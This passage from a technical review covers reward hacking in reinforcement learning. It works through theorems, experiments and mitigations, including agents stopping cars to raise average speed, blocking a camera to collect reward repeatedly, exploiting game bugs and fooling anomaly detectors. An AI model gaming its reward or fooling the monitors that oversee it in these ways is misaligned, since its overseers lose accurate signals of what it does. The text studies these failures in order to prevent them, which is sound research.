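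Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of about 14.1. If it starts with too little revenue and engagement, its first changes may well increase true utility.

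The loss in this example is limited because pushing a quantity below zero also uses up resources. In a different example, the loss can be unlimited. Let x be a quantity in the proxy and y one that the designer left out. Either can fall below zero, like a bank balance, but x + y can be at most 10. Let true utility be −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, so that each extra unit of a quantity adds less utility than the one before.

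| x (in the proxy) | y (left out) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −148 |
| 20 | −10 | −22,026 |

The robot does good until x reaches 5, and after that the harm has no limit. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The quantity left out can fall far enough. If y could not go below 0, utility would never fall below about −1.
- The trade-off gets worse as it continues. If utility were simply x + y, it would stay at 10 however far the robot went.
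- The robot keeps optimising. If it stopped at x = 5, it would reach the best possible outcome.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the second assumption more generally. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable.

Utility cannot become "arbitrarily low" in the finite Markov decision processes of the earlier theorem. For example, if rewards are never below −1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a value below −100. But in these processes too, early gains in true reward don't show that a proxy is safe.

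Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same model to suggest two ways to avoid the harm. One is for the robot to keep every omitted quantity constant. Gains on a suitable proxy are then also gains in true utility, though they acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The other is for the person to keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently adds the most utility for the resources it uses, which in the table is x until the two quantities are equal. Small changes then raise true utility, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. If the robot might destroy any amount of y for a tiny gain in x, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

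### Small reversals and unlikely ones

A proxy with only a trivial flaw is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. In the two-room house, suppose the proxy is (1, 0.999) and the true reward is (1, 1). The two rewards rank some pairs of randomized policies in opposite orders, but switching to a policy with higher proxy value never lowers true value by more than 0.001. The best policy under either reward is to clean both rooms.

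If a proxy is within b of the true reward for every state and action, a change of policy that raises proxy value can lower true value by at most 2b/(1 − γ). For b = 0.001, this limit is 0.02 at γ = 0.9 and 0.2 at γ = 0.99. It is twice the earlier limit on the harm from small bonuses because the proxy's errors can be positive or negative.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a similar limit for inaccurate simulators, where errors build up faster. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and for any action the simulator assigns at most 0.1% of the probability to the wrong next states. At γ = 0.9, each policy's return in the simulator differs from its real return by at most about 0.09, out of a maximum of 10. At γ = 0.99, the limit is about 9 out of 100.

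A reward error can be serious even if it is small compared with the largest reward. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, overvaluing the subgoal by 6 kept the agent from a goal worth 100, because the agent could collect the extra 6 on every step.

The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its numbers greatly but leaves every ranking the same, while reversing the sign of a very small reward barely changes its numbers but reverses every ranking. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) therefore removes the effects of shaping and S′-redistribution, rescales both rewards to the same size and then measures the distance between them. A small distance guarantees a limit on how much true reward an agent can lose by moving to a policy with higher proxy value. *Quantifying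 the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version in which 0 means identical rankings and 1 means opposite rankings. Calculating the distance requires the true reward, so it is more useful for testing methods than for checking a proxy when nobody can write down the true reward.

The definition of hackability also doesn't account for how likely training is to reach the policies it compares. It is symmetric, so it counts policies with low proxy value and very high true value. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and that failing to do so is hardly reward hacking. They suggest weighting reversals by the probability that training encounters them, but this would require a model of the training process.

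They also argue that a reward for a narrow task can't be a safe substitute for everything people care about, because the pair will almost always be hackable. This follows from the theorem, but it doesn't establish whether a particular agent would do harm. By the same standard, almost every reward function in this field is unsafe, including those that have produced good agents.

One way to narrow the definition is to compare only two policies, the one the agent starts from and the one it ends with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares a reference policy with a trained policy in this way. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the proxy correlates with true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs if the resulting policy earns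 less true reward than the reference policy.

Whether training on a proxy lowers the true value can depend on the starting policy, even when the proxy and the trained policy are the same. Suppose the robot in the two-room house trains on the attic reward until it always cleans the attic and never the kitchen, for a true value of 1. If it started by cleaning each room half the time, the true value stays at 1. If it started by cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time, the true value falls from 1.5 to 1.

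## What happens as agents optimise a wrong reward harder

The hackability theorem shows that almost any proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly, but a weak agent may never find those policies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) tested whether stronger agents find them. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different strengths on each proxy and scored the agents by the true reward.

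### Nine wrong rewards

In the traffic task, the agent drives some of the cars on a highway, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. In the COVID task, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth task is the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

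Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in proxy rewards. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives one too much or too little weight. An ontological error replaces a quantity with a different one meant to capture the same idea, such as speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on highways may push it onto local streets.

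They measured an agent's strength mainly by the size of its neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Sudden fall |
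| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Weight on health too small | Misweighting | No fall |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Sudden fall |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Misweighting | No fall |
| *Riverraid* | Surviving without shooting replaces the score | Ontological | No fall |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Fall, but not sudden |

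True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They chose the flaws themselves, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

### The car that stops

The clearest case is the merging task, where cars on a ramp join a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway cars no longer had to slow down and greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, so the average speed rose.

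Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with 3 kilometres to go. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone slows to 25 metres per second, each trip takes 120 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 30 metres per second and finish in 100 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed from 25 to 28.5 metres per second, but it also makes the average commute longer unless the stopped car arrives within 500 seconds. The average commute grows without limit as the car waits, even though a stopped car lowers the average speed by only 1.5 metres per second.

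*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the same exploit in its version of the task, where the automated cars block the ramp so that other cars can't merge.

The change may be sudden because a larger network can represent more policies. Adding policies can't lower the best achievable proxy value, but the true value of the policy that achieves it may rise or fall. If only a large enough network can learn when to stop, agents will keep merging until their networks reach that size, then switch to stopping. As Pan and colleagues point out, results from smaller agents would give little warning of this switch.

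The COVID and glucose results depend more on what counts as the true reward. Larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true reward fell because it included the political cost of restricting people before there were visible signs of infection. Larger glucose agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. A patient who gets insulin free might prefer the larger agents' treatment because it lowers health risk.

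In most of the cases, runs with more proxy reward tended to have more true reward, even when training on the proxy did harm. The correlation was negative only in the merging task with the speed proxy. Pan and colleagues measured each correlation over 30 runs of a single policy, so the correlations are weak evidence of what happens when the agent switches to a different policy.

### Harmless proxies and other kinds of strength

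Among *Riverraid* agents rewarded for surviving without shooting, those with larger networks did better on the true reward, the game's score. They steered more skilfully, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. But some agents earned a high proxy reward by finding a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued.

The other *Riverraid* proxy, which penalised jerky movement too little, was harmless across network sizes. But with longer training, true reward first rose along with proxy reward and then fell. A proxy that is harmless when agents are made stronger in one way may therefore fail when they are made stronger in another.

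Pan and colleagues also gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration, and gave COVID agents better information by testing more of the population. True reward fell in both cases, though only slightly in the COVID task, while proxy reward stayed about the same. These agents fit the idea of reward hacking less well because they didn't gain from the flaw in the reward. The evidence about network size is much broader, since these two tests and the one on training time each used only one task.

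### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

Designers may rarely be able to measure true reward, so Pan and colleagues created Polynomaly, an anomaly-detection task in which a program must decide whether a policy is acceptable or problematic without seeing its true reward. The program gets a trusted policy with moderate performance, in practice a small or medium-sized network.

Their detectors ran the unknown policy and compared its action probabilities in each situation with the trusted policy's. One detector averaged the differences over a run, and another took the gap between the smallest and largest differences. They scored each detector by how often it gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%.

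No detector did well on all five tasks. The averaging detector scored 89% on the task where a highway narrows from four lanes to one, but only 55% on the merging task with the speed proxy and 60% on COVID. The range detector scored 88% on COVID but only 57% when the traffic proxy had a scope error. These scores are imprecise because the benchmark has only 74 policies, 13 of them for the COVID task. If a detector were added to the training reward, the agent could learn to fool it.

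### Why true reward rises and then falls

True reward often rises at first because a proxy is usually related to the task. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, predicts that true reward will later fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this turning point using visit counts.

In the two-room house example, the robot cleans the attic with probability x and the kitchen with probability y. Suppose the proxy reward is x + 0.2y, but the true reward is x − 0.3y because the owner dislikes having the robot in the kitchen. The arrows for the two rewards are 28° apart. The robot starts in the middle of the square of possible policies and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

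| Policy (x, y) | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| At the edge: (1, 0.6) | 1.12 | 0.82 |
| Best for the proxy: (1, 1) | 1.20 | 0.70 |

On the first stretch, the robot mostly learns to clean the attic, which both rewards favour. At the edge of the square, it already cleans the attic every time, so it can gain more proxy reward only by cleaning the kitchen more often, which lowers the true value.

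In a larger environment, the possible visit counts form a solid with many flat sides. If the arrows are less than 90° apart, the first part of the optimisation path, through the interior, always raises true value. Whenever the path meets a new side it has to turn, and each turn takes it further from the direction of the proxy's arrow. The risk that true value will fall therefore grows as optimisation continues, and is greater when the proxy is less accurate. Practical learning algorithms follow this path only roughly.

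Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such falls occur in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transitions between up to 512 states. They made ten proxies for each true reward by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions, then increased the optimisation strength step by step. True reward fell after some point in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it shows that falls are easy to produce but not how often they occur with rewards that people write.

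### Stopping early and what it costs

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward's arrow is within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step can lower such a true reward only if it points more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's arrow. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin(θ) · ‖R‖

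where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's arrow, ignoring any part that does not affect the ranking of policies. In the house, θ = 28° gives a threshold of about 0.48. The robot gains 1.02 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only 0.2 along the edge, so it stops at the edge with a true value of 0.82.

The rule has to guard against every true reward within the angle, even though most of them might have kept rising. If the owner had wanted a clean kitchen, with a true reward of x + 0.3y, the robot would have stopped at 1.18 instead of reaching 1.30.

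In the experiments, early stopping prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The designer needs a reliable upper limit on θ, because an underestimate can remove the protection. Estimating visit counts also takes a lot of computation in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

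### Checking driving rewards on paper

A designer who can't estimate θ can still look for mistakes in the reward before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight sanity checks and applied them to rewards from 19 papers on self-driving cars. They examined ten of these papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

Knox and colleagues checked reward functions by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. People would agree that staying parked is better, but the crash had the higher return in seven of the nine papers for which they could calculate both returns. This happens when the rewards for the first half of the drive add up to more than the collision penalty.

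A reward can pass this check and still make driving better than parking for a car that crashes far too often. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre drive, loses 20 if it crashes and earns nothing while parked. A completed drive is worth 10 and a crash halfway is worth −15. Driving then scores better than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 20 kilometres. To make parking better for any car that crashes more than once per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about a million.

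Under all nine published rewards, a car that crashed as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still have earned more than a parked one. Even under the strictest reward, a car could have crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver and still earned more than a parked one. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

With a very large penalty, an inexperienced agent might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or using a small penalty at first and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves.

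At least 13 of the 19 papers added shaping, such as rewards for staying in the centre of the lane or steering straight. Of the ten papers examined in detail, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed policy invariance. Other checks look for missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice and incomplete descriptions of the task. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison of drives into a score for how well a reward's rankings match a person's, but the score is only as reliable as the person's stated preferences.

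All eight teams that described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. This may be why the papers contained no catastrophic loopholes, since designers would have noticed and removed them. But Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than the test agents. If so, the final agent may find flaws that the test agents missed.

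### Rewards that suit only one learner

Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to the agent used for testing. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then tested the consequences in a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid, where an agent should eat as often as possible but can't eat while thirsty.

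They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, each assigning one number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 almost completely changed how the rewards ranked by true performance (rank correlation 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). With one of the rewards, agents earned more than seven times as much true reward at 0.8 as at 0.99. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, the correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

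Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. Almost everyone added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the true reward alone.

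The usual mistake was to rate how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this sensible-looking reward is to stay by the water and drink forever, because an agent that sets off for the food may become thirsty on the way and then lose 1 on every step back to the water.

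Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had discarded a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The required margin was only 2% of the theoretical maximum score, so some of these cases may be due to chance. The 68% rate also comes from a single small grid.

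### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments also suggest that stronger optimisation exposes flaws in a reward, but their evidence is less direct than Pan and colleagues' comparison of network sizes.

One way an agent can optimise a reward harder is by planning further ahead. *MONA* (2025) describes a grid world in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with another box and collect the reward more than once. According to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), agents that optimised reward over the whole episode did this 91.5% of the time. Agents that optimised over a short horizon, with extra reward for actions approved by an ideal overseer, never did. The experiment changed both the horizon and the reward, so it can't isolate the effect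 of planning. But Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell less severely for short-sighted agents.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) found hacking in 21.3% of 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. It typically appeared midway through training, and in 24% of cases suddenly. This is weak evidence about how agent strength affects hacking, because they did not compare network sizes and they designed three of their 15 environments to provoke hacking.

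An agent trained for longer can also leave a neglected quantity at an extreme, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, removed a penalty on waist rotation while training a simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground. The robot then kept its waist twisted to the 45° limit on every step, yet it had a higher recorded reward and fell less often than a corrected policy. This is a single series of training runs, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

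More optimisation can help when the reward is close to the task. *CaRL* (2025) reports that PPO failed to optimise a popular, complex driving reward when training batches were larger. With a simpler reward, based mainly on how much of the route the car completed, larger batches improved performance. The agent could not learn from the complex reward, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

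*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested automated systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the reward using the results. The researchers scored the robots with each environment's built-in reward, which is itself a proxy. On humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference score, and two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies earned similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the built-in reward was at fault, not just the training. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The researchers expect stronger search to widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless the objective or feedback includes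 naturalness, but have not measured this.

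## Limiting reward hacking when the reward is known to be imperfect

A designer may know that a reward is wrong somewhere without knowing where. Early stopping limits the damage by ending training sooner. Other methods change what the agent maximises, and each requires further knowledge about the task. These methods matter mainly for faults in the task reward, since potential-based shaping already protects against badly chosen shaping rewards.

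### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about the true one, valid only for the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to encounter only grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward does not penalize, so a robot that optimizes the reward as written drives straight through it.

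They assume that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in training)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate true reward. Suppose the designer could penalise grass or ignore it. If grass is bad, the path around it has a true return of 10 and the path across it 7. If grass is harmless, the returns are 10 and 12, because the path across is shorter. With β = 1, the designer would include the penalty 95% of the time if grass is bad and 12% of the time if it is harmless. If both cases were equally likely before seeing the penalty, the probability that grass is bad rises to 89% after seeing it.

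The training map contains no lava, so every possible lava reward gives the same training returns, and this calculation leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

The robot then has to plan under that uncertainty. Suppose the target is worth 20 and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, while the detour takes eight and avoids the lava. If entering lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, the direct route is worth 6, 16 or 26, and the detour is always worth 12. The direct route averages 16, so a robot that maximised expected reward would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead compares the worst cases, 6 and 12, and takes the detour.

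The method also helps when a robot has two sensors whose readings match in training but differ on lava, which one sensor registers as the target. Rewards based on either sensor fit the training environment equally well, so the robot heads for a target that both sensors detect.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often robots entered lava on test maps where it covered 5% of the cells. Their method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, and still helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per cell. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

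Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes we know which proxies the designer chose from and how the agent would behave under each. The candidate rewards must also include something close to the true reward. The model treats designers' errors as random, whereas most of the faulty rewards in Booth and colleagues' study came from the same mistake. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier by letting them write a separate reward for each of several environments. The method then combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence about the true reward.

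### When any observed reward might be false

A reward can also be wrong because of a faulty sensor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They prove that no agent can do well if the errors can take any form.

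Suppose the robot has 100 steps to divide between showering, where it observes a reward of 1, and baking, where it observes 0. Both observations may be correct, or both may be the reverse of the truth. The robot sees the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it showers for x steps, it loses 100 − x compared with the best policy when the observations are correct, and x when they are reversed. One of these losses is at least 50, half the loss of the worst possible policy. The general proof pairs every possible world with another in which each true reward R becomes 1 − R but the agent observes the same rewards.

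An agent needs to assume some limit on the errors in its reward. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are safe and that at most q of the others give false rewards. They reject the assumption that every error is small, because a faulty sensor can report the maximum reward in a worthless state. Even under these assumptions, an agent that tries to reason about the errors can do almost as badly as possible if it learns about each state's reward only by visiting that state.

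Richer data can solve this problem. If the robot can also learn about the shower from a person's stories or from a supervisor elsewhere, a short circuit in the shower no longer corrupts all the evidence. When at most q sources are wrong, 2q + 1 independent reports about the same state are enough to identify its true reward, because most of them are correct.

The agent can also choose at random among states whose observed reward is high enough, a method Everitt and colleagues call quantilisation. Suppose 200 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and at most 10 states are corrupt. An agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward may end up in a corrupt state whose true reward is 0. An agent that picks one of the 200 at random has at most a 5% chance of landing in a corrupt state, and its average true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. This method requires good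 states to be much more common than corrupt ones. The calculation also assumes that the agent can stay in whichever state it picks, which Everitt and colleagues say is rarely possible outside toy problems.

### Proxies that work for a reference policy

A designer often has a policy that behaves acceptably, such as a model of human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this reference policy to define both a reasonable proxy and reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

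In the traffic task from the previous section, higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so we can't infer from this correlation what happens when a car does. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, the correlation-based definition lets the proxy and true rewards disagree by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches.

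The correlation also limits how far a new policy can go wrong. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy. An agent can profit from the remainder only by changing its visit counts. Scale the visit counts to add up to 1, and measure the change by

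χ² = Σ (d_new − d_ref)² / d_ref

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the profit from the remainder to √(1 − r²) · √χ², which gives

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²] / r

Suppose r = 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² = 0.36, the true reward rises by at least (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6)/0.8 = 0.175. If χ² = 1, this lower bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

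Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Because χ² divides by d_ref, the penalty is severe for increases in behaviour that was rare under the reference policy. Raising an action's share of all visits from 1% to 10% adds 0.81 to χ², while raising it from 50% to 59% adds only 0.016.

### Why action probabilities are a weaker guide

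Changes in the agent's action probabilities are easier to penalise than changes in its visit counts, because a program can read the probabilities directly from the policy. But a small change in action probabilities can have a large effect over a long run. Suppose the reference policy leaves a room through a one-way door with probability 1% on each step. At γ = 0.99, it spends about 50% of its discounted time in the room. If a new policy leaves with probability 2%, its share of time in the room falls to 34%. The χ² divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the run, is about 0.003, but the divergence between their visit counts is 0.11.

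If the true reward is 1 inside and −1 outside, and the proxy is the reverse, the new policy gains 0.33 in proxy reward and loses 0.33 in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction but add states where the two rewards agree, so that the overall correlation is positive. They prove that for any penalty of this type, however strong, there is an environment where the penalised objective improves while true reward falls.

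In practice, they estimate changes in visit counts by training a discriminator, much like the one in imitation learning, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. They tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and on the tomato-watering world. In their glucose task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy is cost, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with each method's best penalty weight.

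| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −74,800 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that came from training on the proxy alone. Penalising visit counts also clearly improved on the reference policy in the glucose and tomato tasks, where penalising action probabilities brought little or no improvement. On the COVID task, penalising visit counts closed only about 11% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

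These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty weights by measuring true reward, which a designer usually can't do. The guarantee is also limited because, in some environments where a better policy exists, the formula can't confirm that any policy is an improvement.

### Planning for the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses the same correlation but calculates the exact worst case. If g is the proxy gain, the lowest possible true gain is

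r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

In the example with χ² = 0.36, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.175. Geometrically, the two rewards and the change of policy are vectors, and r is the cosine of the angle between the rewards. The change of policy has length √χ² and a component g along the proxy. The worst true reward is the one that, at that angle to the proxy, points most directly against the remaining component.

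Both formulas are positive exactly when g/√χ² exceeds √(1 − r²), the sine of the angle. This is another form of the early-stopping rule, with distance measured from the reference policy. The same policies therefore count as safe improvements under both methods, but their rankings can differ.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This excludes many implausible worst cases. The table compares true rewards in a new set of runs.

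| Task | Reference policy | Laidlaw and colleagues' method | Worst-case method | Worst-case method with known features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| COVID | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | not tested |

The worst-case method earned less true reward on the traffic and tomato tasks but had better worst-case scores on all four tasks. On the traffic task, its worst-case score was −268, compared with about −19,600 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Part of the difference came from training the discriminator more thoroughly, which made the agent less likely to enter states that the reference policy never visits.

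However, the reference policy's worst-case score is 0 by definition. The basic method's scores were negative on every task, so the theorem did not guarantee that any of its policies improved on the reference policy, although all of them did. The version with known features scored above 0 on both of its tasks, but below 0 when the worst case could also include features of the true reward that were missing from training.

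Choosing r is also difficult. On the traffic task, the basic method did worse than the reference policy at seven of the nine values tested. Assuming too low a correlation should only make an agent more cautious, so at least some of these failures probably come from imperfect training. Choosing the value with the best worst-case score would have avoided them without measuring true reward.

If the designer can obtain true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, they can estimate the correlation r directly. With 100 independent examples and a measured correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious designer would use the lower end.

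### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, needs neither a reference policy nor a correlation. The agent learns several estimates of each action's value and receives reward ratings from several annotators. It chooses the action with the highest

average value / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

where σ_m measures disagreement among the value estimates, σ_h measures disagreement among the annotators, and λ, α and β are weights. With Singha's settings, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action worth 4 with a total disagreement of 1 scores 2, so it loses to an action worth 3 with a disagreement of 0.2, which scores 2.5.

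When values are negative, disagreement raises an action's score instead of lowering it. An action worth −4 with a disagreement of 1 scores −2, so it beats an action worth −3 with no disagreement.

Singha tested the method in grids with a goal worth 10 and traps that gave a reward of 4 but had a low true value. In the smallest grid, the agent visited traps about 0 times per episode, compared with 16 for ordinary Q-learning. This is weak evidence because the simulated annotators disagreed most about the traps, which helped the agent identify them. Without the annotators, it still made only 4 visits.

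An agent can also avoid traps without completing the task. The agent's true return was −4.0, which is what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps at −0.1 each and never reaching the goal. Its observed return of 9.1 doesn't fit that explanation. Singha also reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, but the difference is 13.1.

### Short-sighted agents with a far-sighted overseer

Many exploits require preparation that pays off only later. MONA (Farquhar et al., 2025), the method from the camera experiment in the previous section, removes the incentive to prepare. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of its current action. The overseer considers the long-term consequences, so the agent can still learn tasks that take many steps.

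Suppose blocking the camera takes five extra steps at −0.01 each and lets the agent collect a second reward of 1. An agent that plans over the whole episode expects to gain 0.95. A short-sighted agent considers only the immediate penalty for each step, so it has no reason to take the step if the overseer disapproves. The overseer's approval works much like shaping with the ideal potential, except that the overseer has to judge the later consequences by the true reward.

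The camera experiment used an ideal overseer, but a real one might approve the first step of an exploit without recognising it. The method also does not protect against a fault that the agent can exploit in a single step.

### What caution costs

All these methods can lose reward when the proxy is accurate. Suppose a proxy is perfect but the designer assumes a correlation of 0.8. A policy with a proxy gain of 0.5 and a χ² of 1 would gain 0.5 in true reward, but Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives −0.125, so the agent stays with the reference policy. With an assumed correlation of 0.95, the formula would give about 0.20 and the agent would accept the change. With MONA, the agent gives up any good plan whose early steps the overseer doesn't recognize as valuable.

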